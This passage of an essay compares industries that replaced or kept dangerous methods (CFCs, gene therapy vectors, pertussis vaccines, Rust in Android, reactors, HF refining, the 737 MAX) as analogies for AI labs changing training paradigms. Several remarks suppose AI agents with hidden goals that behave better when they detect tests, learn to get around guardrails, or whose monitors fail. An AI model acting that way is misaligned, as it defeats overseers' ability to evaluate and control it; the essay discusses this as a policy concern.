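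Neither the treaty nor the substitutes changed much in those three weeks, so the new measurements almost certainly explain the timing, though they don't fully explain the decision. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects that week, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that managers knew the findings would bring stricter rules. They argue that the company had already chosen its direction in 1986.

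The treaty mattered mostly because it created a market for CFC substitutes. They would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few customers would pay that voluntarily. CFCs had become barely profitable, whereas the substitutes were difficult to make, so DuPont expected less competition and better margins from them. Having substitutes had not been enough in the early 1980s, but it made the treaty much easier to agree on because governments had less reason to fear losing refrigeration.

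Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that science, politics and economic incentives were all necessary. Their evidence suggests that the prospect of regulation contributed most to DuPont's 1986 shift, because the company changed course while scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole. But the discovery of the hole had made regulation likely again, and the science later helped turn a partial cut into a full exit.

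Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 treaty a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and credits much of what followed to later revisions and to the industries that used CFCs. Electronics companies, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or processes that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline to the end of 1995. DuPont's decision came 14 years after the first warning, and American production ended about seven years after that.

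Customers hardly noticed the higher price. Suppose a $600 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs. A substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3%. But the substitutes also had hazards. Some still damaged the ozone layer slightly, and HFC-134a is a powerful greenhouse gas, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce HFCs too.

DuPont's pledge closely resembles Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Both left the company to judge the evidence. DuPont kept its word only after 13 years, and shortly before that it was still refusing to act. Its decision to stop funding work on substitutes is also a warning for labs, because the company still needed several years to develop them when the evidence went against its product.

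More encouragingly, a company can profit from a rule that its rivals are less ready for. Maxwell and Briscoe describe coalitions of "the green and the greedy". A lab well ahead in developing a safer training method might likewise lobby for a law that favoured it.

The comparison with DuPont fails because the company had much less at stake. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, whereas nearly everything Anthropic and OpenAI sell comes from models trained under the current paradigm. The evidence was also clearer, since scientists could measure ozone and chlorine directly and the public could easily understand a hole in the ozone layer. The closest equivalents to that evidence in AI are incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and researchers still dispute whether those show a fault in the training paradigm.

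### Viral vectors in gene therapy

Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1) are born without T cells, which the body needs to fight infection. Most die within a year unless doctors restore their immune system. Blanco, Izotova and colleagues (2020) report in *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches* that more than 90% of children with severe immunodeficiencies survive a transplant from a matched sibling, but fewer than 20% have such a donor. With other donors, survival has been about 60% to 75%.

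In 1999 doctors in Paris began trying gene therapy on boys without a matched donor, and a London hospital soon followed. They took stem cells from each boy's bone marrow and infected them with a disabled mouse leukaemia virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. The virus acted as a vector, inserting the gene into the cells' DNA, and the doctors then returned the cells to the boy.

The treatment worked very well at first. T cells recovered in 19 of the 20 children, and 18 of the 20 were alive at the last published follow-up. But six children, five in Paris and one in London, developed leukaemia between two and 14 years after treatment. One of them died, and chemotherapy worked for the other five.

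The cause of the leukaemia was a part of the virus called an enhancer, which makes nearby genes more active. In some cells the virus had inserted itself beside LMO2, a gene that can cause cancer when switched on in the wrong cells. The enhancer switched LMO2 on, the cells multiplied, and further mutations turned some of them into leukaemia.

Researchers had widely discussed this risk before the trials, according to *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2 Are Predictive of the Leukemias*, but nobody had seen a case. They also expected the virus to insert itself at random, which would have made a dangerous insertion rare in any one cell, but it inserts more often in the control regions of active genes.

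Even a small chance per cell would have been a concern, because each child received so many cells. Suppose a baby weighing 7 kilograms received 3 million corrected cells per kilogram, roughly the minimum for a good result. If one insertion in a million landed beside a particular cancer gene, the baby would receive about 21 such cells. Most would never become cancerous, but a single cell that did could be enough to cause the disease.

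Regulators decided to stop these trials. *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* recounts that the French health authority suspended them immediately after the first two leukaemias, in late 2002 and early 2003. American regulators also halted 27 trials that used similar vectors.

Researchers then redesigned the vector, replacing the viral enhancer with a short piece of human DNA to switch on the therapeutic gene. Doctors began treating children with this "self-inactivating" version around 2010, about eight years after the first leukaemia. The new vector inserted itself in much the same places, but afterwards fewer of the surviving cells had insertions near cancer genes. This makes sense if the old enhancer had been helping those cells outgrow the others.

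An early report on the new vector covered nine children, eight of whom survived. The ninth died of an infection he already had. Immune recovery was about as good as in the first trials, and nobody had developed leukaemia after a median of 7.9 years. If the risk had still been 30%, as in those trials (six of 20), the chance of seeing no cases among nine children would have been about 4% (0.7⁹). The new vector was therefore very probably safer. But if the risk had fallen only to 5%, the chance of seeing no cases would still have been 63%, and some of the original leukaemias took longer than 7.9 years to appear.

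Many later trials use vectors made from lentiviruses (the family that includes HIV), which insert themselves in a safer pattern. *Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy*, a 2023 review, reports another 44 SCID-X1 patients successfully treated with them. In an early group of eight infants, seven had normal T cells within about six months. These infants also received a low dose of chemotherapy to make room for the corrected cells. Their B cells, which make antibodies, recovered better than in the earlier trials, so the redesign seems to have reduced the treatment's effectiveness little, if at all.

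A safer type of vector isn't safe in every treatment. In 2024 Christine Duncan and colleagues reported blood cancers in seven of 67 boys treated with a lentiviral vector for the brain disease cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy. That vector also inactivated its own enhancer, but it contained a strong viral switch to turn on the therapeutic gene.

A field can also keep using an older method despite its risks. Doctors used the older type of vector to treat another immune deficiency, ADA-SCID. *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* describes only one leukaemia in its cohort after more than 20 years of follow-up, and concludes that the benefits of Strimvelis, the approved European treatment, still outweigh the risks.

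This case supports those who want to keep and repair the current AI paradigm. Researchers kept the stem cells, the general technique and most of their expertise, and replaced the component that caused the cancer. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be closer to swapping one technique than to changing the training objective.

They did this by reading the DNA of the leukaemia cells and finding the inserted virus next to the cancer gene. AI researchers can sometimes trace bad behaviour to particular training tasks, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but they can't yet read a goal from a network's weights nearly as reliably.

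The decision was also much easier because the trials had few patients and no sales, and regulators already had the power to stop them. Stopping still had a drawback. A child with no matched donor might have had a better chance with the flawed vector than with a transplant, since 90% of the treated children survived. People who urgently need a treatment can reasonably accept a risk like this for themselves, but most people exposed to the risks of frontier AI have never been asked whether they accept them.

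### Whooping cough vaccines

Whooping cough is a bacterial infection that is most dangerous to young babies. From the 1940s, American children received a vaccine made from whole killed bacteria. Reported cases fell from around 200,000 a year to about 1,000 in 1976.

The whole-cell vaccine often caused fever, pain and swelling. An American study of 15,752 doses, published in 1981, found a seizure after about one dose in 1,750. These seizures usually came with a fever and rarely did lasting harm. A more serious accusation was that the vaccine damaged children's brains. In 1974 doctors at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London described 36 children with neurological illnesses that they thought might be connected with the vaccine.

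Public confidence collapsed in several countries. British vaccination rates fell from about 80% to 30% within a few years, and large epidemics followed. In Japan, two babies died soon after vaccination in the winter of 1974–75. The government suspended the vaccine, then resumed it for older children, but many parents declined it. In 1979 Japan had about 13,000 cases and 41 deaths.

Japanese researchers developed an acellular whooping cough vaccine, which contains a few purified proteins from the bacterium instead of the whole cell. Japan adopted it in 1981, about six years after the deaths that caused alarm about the whole-cell vaccine. In the United States, lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market, and Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1986. Regulators approved acellular vaccines for older children in 1991 and for babies in 1996, and in 1997 the government's advisers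 recommended them for all five childhood doses. Britain didn't switch until 2004.

The new whooping cough vaccine had fewer side effects than the old one. After Canada adopted it, hospital admissions for vaccine-related fever seizures fell by 79%. The new vaccine also seemed to protect children better. Two large trials published in 1996 measured how much each vaccine reduced the risk of whooping cough.

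| Trial | Whole-cell vaccine | Acellular vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 48% | 59% with two proteins, 85% with five |
| Italy | 36% | 84% for each of two products |

These results were a misleading guide to the switch. Both trials used the same American manufacturer's whole-cell vaccine, which turned out to be much weaker than the best whole-cell vaccines. They also followed children for only about two years, which was too short to show how long protection would last.

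The weakness became clear when children who had received only acellular doses grew older. Nicola Klein and colleagues compared 277 children who had whooping cough during a 2010 outbreak in California with 3,318 who had tested negative. They found that the odds of catching the disease rose by about 42% with each year after the fifth dose, which multiplies the odds by about 5.8 over five years (1.42⁵). If the vaccine at first cut a child's risk by 95%, the remaining risk would grow from 5% to about 29% after five years, and protection would fall to around 71%.

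In another study, Klein's group compared the two vaccines directly and found that teenagers whose first four doses had been the new acellular vaccine had nearly six times the odds of whooping cough of those who had received four whole-cell doses. In experiments on baboons, acellular vaccines kept the animals from falling ill but didn't stop them from carrying the bacterium and infecting others. Baboons that had received the whole-cell vaccine cleared the bacterium in about half the time.

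In 2012 the United States reported 48,277 cases of whooping cough, the most since 1955. Better testing explains part of the increase, and the totals were still far below those before vaccination. Health authorities have added doses instead of returning to whole-cell vaccines. American teenagers have had a booster since 2005, and many countries now vaccinate pregnant women, which prevents about 90% of cases in their newborn babies. The World Health Organization advises countries that still use whole-cell vaccines for babies to keep them.

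The old vaccine did cause fevers and seizures, but the fear that did most to turn parents against it, that it caused brain disease, was mostly unfounded. In 2006, Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain disease doctors had attributed to the vaccine. Eleven of them had mutations in a gene that causes severe childhood epilepsy.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of an alignment tax. Health authorities accepted weaker protection in exchange for fewer side effects, and they underestimated the loss of protection because it took years to appear. A lab that switched training methods could make the same mistake if it compared the new model with a poor version of the old one, or relied on tests that missed a loss users would notice only later. It could also limit the damage in a similar way, by adding checks or computation to make up for the new model's weaknesses.

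Manufacturers could switch partly because families had little choice of vaccine. Once a country's health authorities recommended the new type, clinics largely stopped offering the old one, so a manufacturer that switched didn't lose customers to a rival that hadn't. An AI lab that switched could lose customers this way, because they can change supplier within weeks.

A lab could also pause without a replacement, as Sweden did with its whooping cough vaccine, or keep its existing method, as Britain did. Sweden stopped using its whole-cell vaccine in 1979 and had no general replacement until 1996, so children caught the disease in large numbers in between. Britain kept the old vaccine, persuaded parents to use it again and had vaccinated more than 90% of children by the early 1990s. Britain's decision was probably better, because the evidence that the vaccine caused brain damage proved weak.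 But the worst plausible harm from a vaccine was limited and doctors could look for it case by case, so acting on a warning about AI might be worthwhile even if the warning later proved false.

### Memory-safe code in Android

Much of the software in phones and computers is written in C and C++, programming languages that let a programmer control memory directly. A mistake can make a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved, or use memory after giving it up. An attacker can exploit either mistake to take over the device. Researchers first reported such flaws in 1972, according to Google's *Secure by Design* (2024), and half a century of better tools did not get rid of them.

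Rust, a programming language whose first stable version came out in 2015, checks how a program uses memory before the program runs and rejects most code that could make these mistakes. Around 2019, the team behind Android, Google's phone operating system, began moving new work to memory-safe languages. The team did so because memory flaws were becoming increasingly expensive to manage (Google, 2024), and no regulator ordered the change. It came about 47 years after the first warning, but only about four years after Rust became a practical alternative.

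The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same period. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

Google did this while leaving most of the old code in place. Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, and the gradual approach worked because flaws are concentrated in new code. People find and fix them over time, so code that nobody is changing gets safer. Google describes the decline with an exponential curve:

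flaws remaining = flaws at the start × e^(−t/λ)

Here t is the age of the code in years and λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With Google's figure of 2.5 years for λ, code with 1,000 flaws would have about 370 left after 2.5 years, 135 after five and 18 after ten. New code would have about 7.4 times as many flaws as five-year-old code. Data from a wider study of open-source software gives a smaller ratio, about 3.4.

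A team that rewrote its old code first would therefore spend most of its effort where there were the fewest flaws to remove. Using Rust only for new code keeps new flaws from replacing the ones people fix. Google also invested in tools that let Rust and C++ work together, so programmers could add a safe component without changing the rest. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) reports that Google took the same approach with the modem in its Pixel 10 phone, adding a Rust component to the old software.

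The Android team seems to have suffered no lasting penalty from adopting Rust. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than similar C++ changes and spend 25% less time in review. Engineers have to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The team compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but the programmers may have chosen Rust for work that suited it. The initial costs included training, new tools and a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation.

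Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as C and C++. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and one known flaw, which the team caught before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, against about 1,000 for C and C++. One flaw is very little data, but even if the true number were five or six, the difference would be around 900-fold. The comparison is still somewhat biased toward Rust, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code.

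*FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes flaws in Rust's core libraries. Even code that follows the safety rules can trigger some of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found many flaws that were 10 or 20 years old, and one that was 27. Old code may therefore have looked safer than it was, partly because people had stopped searching it for flaws.

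Android's latest monthly totals of fixed flaws vary too much to show a trend. Google fixed 25 flaws in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*). These counts include many flaws unrelated to memory, so they don't contradict the decline in memory flaws.

AI is also making old code easier to replace. Full rewrites used to stall because programmers kept adding features to the old version while others copied it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes an estimate that rewriting Bun, a programming tool with 535,496 lines of code, would take a small team a year by hand, with no benefit to users in the meantime. The Bun team later rewrote it quickly with AI.

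Google's security engineers used its Gemini model to translate GIFLIB, an image library of about 3,000 lines, into Rust. They checked that the two versions gave identical results on more than 30 million real images, according to *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026). The tests also exposed a memory flaw in the original library, which Google had already replaced on its own systems by the time outside researchers reported the flaw. The new version ran about as fast, though people had to correct some of Gemini's work. *Google родил терминатора для переписывания легаси* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, is now translating much larger programs, including more than 800,000 lines of an operating system's core.

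Google never had to make its whole product depend on the new method, which is the most useful part of this case for an AI lab. Bengio's plan to start with a guardrail on existing agents has the same advantage. If the guardrail worked, a lab could use the new method for more of the work with each generation of models. Programmers kept using Rust because it made their jobs easier, which suggests that a safer training method would spread faster if it also saved researchers time.

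A trained network is much harder to replace piece by piece than software. A programmer can rewrite one file in Rust and leave the next in C++, but a lab can't train a tenth of a model's weights on a new objective and expect that tenth to be free of the old model's goals. A capable agent might also learn to get around its guardrail, whereas old code doesn't adapt to the safe component beside it.

Android's programmers could also count the flaws in their code each year to see whether the change was working. A lab has no such count of its agents' hidden goals, and the agents may behave better when they can tell they are being tested.

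## Industries that kept the more dangerous method

Reactor builders, oil refiners and Boeing all kept an established method after its dangers had become clear. Refiners had a working alternative, and Boeing could have designed a new aircraft. People still disagree about whether the method reactor builders kept was the more dangerous one.

### Light-water reactors

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to carry the heat away and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are this type.

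Their main weakness is that the fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops. An hour after shutdown, this heat is still about 1.5% of full power, or 45 megawatts in a reactor that normally produces 3,000. If operators can't keep water flowing over the fuel, it melts. Part of the fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Neither accident completely surprised engineers, since American regulators had held long public hearings on emergency cooling in the early 1970s.

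The main alternatives to light-water reactors were gas-cooled reactors, which usually slow the neutrons with graphite, and heavy-water reactors, which use water containing a heavier form of hydrogen. A large mass of graphite warms up slowly, so operators have more time to respond if cooling fails. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) describes light water as probably an inferior technology that won its market. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a post on the blog Understanding Society, goes further and claims that light water blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical".

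The claim about cost is doubtful, because several countries built the alternatives and had mixed results. France began with gas-cooled reactors but switched to light water in 1969, mainly because it expected cheaper electricity. Britain chose an advanced gas-cooled design in 1965, but the first station it ordered, Dungeness B, took 18 years to produce power. The next new reactor type Britain built used light water. In Colorado, the helium-cooled Fort St. Vrain reactor was out of action for much of its ten-year commercial life. Canada's heavy-water reactors have done better, though heavy water is expensive.

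The safety claim is stronger for some designs. In 2023, engineers at China's Shidao Bay plant cut the power to the cooling systems of two small helium-cooled reactors, which cooled down without any action by the operators. But the two reactors together supply only about 200 megawatts of electricity, while a typical light-water reactor supplies around 1,000. Other alternatives have their own hazards. Graphite can burn, sodium coolant reacts violently with water, and a loss of coolant in a Canadian reactor can briefly speed up the reaction. Light-water plants have also caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, so a country that burned coal while waiting for a better reactor would probably have lost more lives.

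The alternatives also had less chance to improve with use. Suppose each doubling of the number of reactors built cuts the cost of the next one by 10%. After 32 reactors, or five doublings, a design costs 59% of its original price (0.9⁵). A rival design that started 20% cheaper but had been built only once would still cost 80% of that original price, about a third more than the established design. Buyers would choose the established design, even though the rival would be cheaper if it had been built as many times.

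Real reactors don't fit this example well, because the cost of building them in the United States rose sharply in the 1970s as companies built more. Tighter safety rules and long delays explain part of the increase. Experience may still have helped light-water reactors by making their faults better known, which reassures buyers and regulators even when prices rise.

The US Navy made the most important early decision when it chose water cooling for its submarine reactors. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran its nuclear programme, wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and the water-cooled *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a second submarine, but replaced it after leaks. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team adapted an aircraft carrier reactor design, and the Shippingport plant opened in Pennsylvania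 in 1957.

Government support and cheap sales then extended light water's lead. The United States offered European buyers loans and enriched uranium, which light-water reactors need. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Here the suppliers of the leading technology subsidised its first users, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis had argued that the owner of a better technology could do so. Cowan concludes that light water was already entrenched by the time its rivals were ready to compete. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* also attributes the choice to factors largely outside the technology, and says that gas-cooled reactors had at first seemed likely to dominate.

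Regulators and power companies improved operator training at light-water reactors after Three Mile Island and added backup power and pumps after Fukushima. Newer light-water designs can cool themselves for three days without outside power. These changes have reduced the danger, but they can't show whether another type of reactor would have been safer with the same investment.

### Hydrofluoric acid in oil refining

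Refineries make alkylate, a high-octane petrol component, by joining small hydrocarbon molecules using an acid catalyst. Some use hydrofluoric acid (HF) and others sulfuric acid, but the basic chemistry is similar. Weber (2024), in *A New Era for Alkylation*, counts about 50 American plants of each kind. HF boils at about 20°C, so a leak can form a toxic cloud that drifts beyond the refinery. Sulfuric acid burns skin badly but mostly stays liquid.

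A 1995 study found that, in the worst cases, HF could reach life-threatening concentrations 2.2 to 5.2 miles away, compared with about 300 feet for sulfuric acid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't issue rules, cites the study in *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022). The Board also cites a 2005 study in which seven refineries each reported that their worst case could affect more than a million people.

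On June 21, 2019, a corroded pipe elbow ruptured in the hydrofluoric acid (HF) unit of a Philadelphia refinery. A cloud of gas, about 95% of it propane, caught fire two minutes later. An operator drained about 339,000 pounds of HF into a separate drum, roughly 65 times as much as escaped. But the fire cut the connection to the pumps for the water cannons meant to wash HF out of the air, and a backup power system also failed. A worker got a pump running by hand about 40 minutes into the accident.

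The refinery estimated that 3,271 pounds of HF escaped into the atmosphere. Six people had minor injuries, and the Board knew of no harm outside the site, although about 117,000 people lived within a mile of it. An exploding vessel threw a 38,000-pound fragment across the Schuylkill River. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia refinery fire report languishes in federal safety agency depleted by Trump* (2021) reports that the Board considered this the third recent near-miss at a refinery using HF.

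The failed pumps show the weakness of what engineers call active safeguards, which have to detect a problem and respond to it. The Board ranks these below "inherently safer design", which removes the hazard. Monitors for AI models are also active safeguards, and the accident they are meant to catch might disable them.

Estimates of the cost of converting differ by a factor of eight. A study commissioned by southern California's air quality regulator estimated that new equipment for a sulfuric acid unit producing 25,000 barrels a day would cost about $110 million. The refinery in Torrance, near Los Angeles, said converting its own unit would cost about $900 million. Suppliers offer conversion designs that they say cost 40% to 60% as much as a new sulfuric acid unit. After converting, refineries would have to handle and regenerate much more acid.

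The disagreement greatly affects the case for switching. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a refinery has a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of a release that does $50 billion of harm to its neighbours. Conversion would save them an expected $10 million a year. At that rate, the savings would cover a conversion cost of $110 million in 11 years, but would take 90 years to cover $900 million.

The refinery's owner would receive little of this benefit. The Philadelphia accident destroyed property worth an estimated $750 million, and the company announced five days later that it would close the refinery. But most of the damage came from burning hydrocarbons, which a sulfuric acid unit also handles. Conversion would remove the danger of an HF cloud and HF corrosion, but the owner would still have to protect the plant against fires.

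Each refinery's owner decides which acid to use, subject to government rules. The Board recommended that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require refineries using HF to study safer alternatives every five years and assess whether they were practicable. It also asked EPA to prioritize inspecting HF units and consider whether HF needed a formal risk evaluation. Board staff anonymously told the Center for Public Integrity that an early 2020 draft had urged EPA to phase out HF in refineries.

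The EPA has changed its requirements with each administration. It required a study of safer alternatives in January 2017, withdrew the requirement in 2019 and adopted a stronger version in 2024. The 2024 rule requires refineries that use hydrofluoric acid (HF) to assess inherently safer technology and adopt at least one practicable protective measure, but a refinery could comply without giving up HF, for example by installing a passive barrier. In its *Status Change Summary* (2024), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted the rule as an adequate response to its recommendation.

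In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed dropping these requirements for existing plants before they were due to take effect in May 2027. New processes would still need an initial study of alternatives. DLA Piper's *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive risk management program* (2026) notes that a court challenge to the 2024 rule is on hold while EPA rewrites it. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*). *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice, still described the change as a proposal on September 24.

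EPA estimates that its wider package would save industry about $235 million to $240 million a year. The agency argues that no specific data shows the 2024 requirements would prevent accidents, and that accidents at regulated sites fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of sites also fell over that period, but the annual accident rate still dropped from about 1.2% to 0.7%.

This is reasonable evidence that ordinary accident prevention has improved, but poor evidence about a rare HF release that could injure thousands. EPA had recognised this problem in 2022, when it found that New Jersey had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to show whether a similar state requirement worked. A regulator that insists on accident statistics before acting may have to wait for the disaster it wants to prevent, and Scher and colleagues have the same worry about AI.

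Chevron did convert its HF unit in Salt Lake City. The unit now uses an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at fairly low temperatures and hardly evaporates. According to The NewsLink Group, Chevron began exploring ionic liquids in 1999, found a suitable catalyst in 2004 and chose the refinery for a ten-barrel-a-day pilot plant in 2009. The pilot ran for five years, and construction of the full-scale unit took three. Oil & Gas Journal's *Chevron’s Salt Lake City refinery starts up ISOALKY unit* (2021) reports that the converted unit can produce 4,500 barrels a day.

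Chevron had an extra reason to go first, because it had developed the technology and was licensing it to others through the engineering company Honeywell UOP. Big West Oil, a neighbouring refiner, then chose the same process for its own HF unit. In Digital Refining's *Big West Oil proceeds with Honeywell to revamp alkylation unit to ISOALKY*, the head of its refining business cited better efficiency and the need to supply lower-sulfur petrol. These conversions show that a refiner can reuse part of a dangerous plant. But Chevron's unit is less than a fifth the size of the one in the California estimate, so it doesn't show what a large refinery would have to pay.

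Most refineries that use hydrofluoric acid (HF) have kept it. In 2022 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted HF units at 46 of 155 operating refineries, although sulfuric acid had been available as an alternative for about 80 years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 first flew in 1967. In December 2010 its main rival, Airbus, announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing was leaning towards an entirely new aircraft. But airlines promised to buy more than 600 neos at the Paris air show in June 2011, and in July American Airlines ordered 260 Airbus jets. American also agreed to take 100 re-engined 737s, a model that Boeing's board didn't approve until August.

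The new engines were too large to fit in the old position under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing had promised customers that pilots who already flew the 737 would need little retraining. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 investigation, Boeing agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required simulator training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. It asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Pilots qualified on the previous 737 could prepare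 for the MAX with a short computer course.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta set off the plane's MCAS flight-control software more than 20 times. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of an existing procedure for a runaway tail control and kept the fleet flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over 30 to 45 years, or one every two to three years. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

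In 2011, Boeing considered designing a new aircraft instead of re-engining an existing one. Its finance chief said then that a new design would cost $10 billion to $12 billion and that re-engining would cost 10% to 15% as much. Re-engining therefore saved Boeing roughly $8.5 billion to $11 billion upfront and several years in competing with Airbus. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion.

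Boeing could have avoided the crashes for much less than the cost of a new aircraft, although a new aircraft may look cheaper in hindsight than what Boeing did. It could have put new engines on the 737, made MCAS use both sensors, and told pilots about the system and trained them for it. Even a $1 million discount on each of the roughly 5,000 aircraft it had sold by early 2019 would have cost about $5 billion. The old airframe made the new engines harder to fit, but Boeing's efforts to avoid extra training made the aircraft much more dangerous.

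After the crashes, Boeing chose to repair the MAX, and the FAA and other regulators decided when it could fly again. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the controls. The FAA also required simulator training and cleared the aircraft in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding.

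Repairing the MAX was probably the right choice by then. Investigators had found the cause, and engineers could recreate the sensor failure in a simulator to test the fix. The rest of the aircraft was mostly well understood, whereas a new one would have taken most of a decade and brought unknown faults. Boeing's newest design at the time, the 787, was grounded for three months in 2013 because of battery fires. Before its own grounding, the MAX had about four fatal crashes per million flights. The repaired aircraft has made at least three million flights, enough for about 12 fatal crashes at that rate, without another crash caused by MCAS.

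Repairing MCAS didn't correct everything that was wrong at Boeing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had failed to refit its bolts. The same manufacturing fault could have occurred on a new design, so it is weak evidence against repairing MCAS, but it suggests that fixing one component leaves a company's habits largely unchanged.

AI labs could use the Boeing 737 MAX as an argument for repairing their current training paradigm. The comparison works best for faults that researchers can find and correct, such as a scoring error. It is weaker for hidden goals, because a model might recognise a test and behave better during it, which an aircraft can't do.

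### What separates the seven cases

The table compares these cases with the four industries that replaced their methods. The penalty is judged by what producers or users had to give up.

| Case | Was the cause clear? | Was a substitute ready? | Penalty for switching | Could they reuse equipment? | Did a rule bind competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs (replaced) | By 1988, after 14 years of dispute | Nearly, after years of neglect | Five to ten times the price, but a small part of most products' cost | Partly | Yes, the ozone treaty |
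| Gene therapy vectors (replaced) | Yes, soon after the first leukaemias | No, it took about eight years | Little or none in effectiveness | Mostly | Yes, regulators halted trials |
| Whooping cough vaccine (replaced) | Yes for fevers, but not for brain damage | Yes, by the time most countries switched | Shorter-lasting protection | Clinics yes, production only partly | In effect, through national recommendations |
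| Memory-safe code in Android (replaced for new code) | Yes | Yes | Training and tools at first, no lasting penalty found | Almost entirely | No |
| Light-water reactors (kept) | Yes for meltdowns, but disputed for the choice of reactor | Only partly tested when light water took the lead | Uncertain, probably large | Little of the reactor or fuel supply | No |
| HF refining (kept by most) | Yes | Yes, for about 80 years | $110 million to $900 million for a large unit | Partly | No |
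| Boeing 737 MAX (repaired) | Yes, within months | No, most of a decade away | At least $10 billion and years of lost sales | Some factories and skills, but not the design | Only a rule requiring repair |

The industries that abandoned a dangerous method didn't always understand the danger better than those that kept one. Refiners know exactly why HF is dangerous, and investigators understood MCAS quickly, whereas parents abandoned the old whooping cough vaccine partly over brain damage that it almost certainly didn't cause. Having a substitute doesn't explain the difference either, since refiners had one and kept using HF, while doctors stopped using the original gene therapy vector before they had a better one. Reusing existing equipment helped Android a great deal, but CFC producers switched even though they could reuse much less.

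Rules and penalties better distinguish the industries that switched from those that did not. In each industry that switched, either an authority put similar pressure on competitors or the new method left producers little worse off. Neither happened in the three industries that kept their methods. Chevron's conversion also fits, because the company could earn money from the new process. A lab facing a large alignment tax, with no rule binding its rivals, would be in much the same position as most HF refiners.

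This pattern is only suggestive, because anyone judging these factors already knows how each case ended. With seven cases and five factors, it is fairly easy to find a combination that fits every case. The factors also affect one another. For example, the prospect of CFC substitutes made it easier to agree on the ozone treaty.

Four replacements in seven cases is not an estimate of how often industries abandon dangerous methods, because these are well-known cases chosen for their outcomes. A different selection could contain six replacements or only one. The count is also arbitrary, since HF refining appears in the table as one case of keeping a method but could be counted as dozens of refineries that kept HF and two that chose to convert. Estimating the rate would require a list of industries that had received a serious warning about an established method, compiled without regard to what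 they did next.
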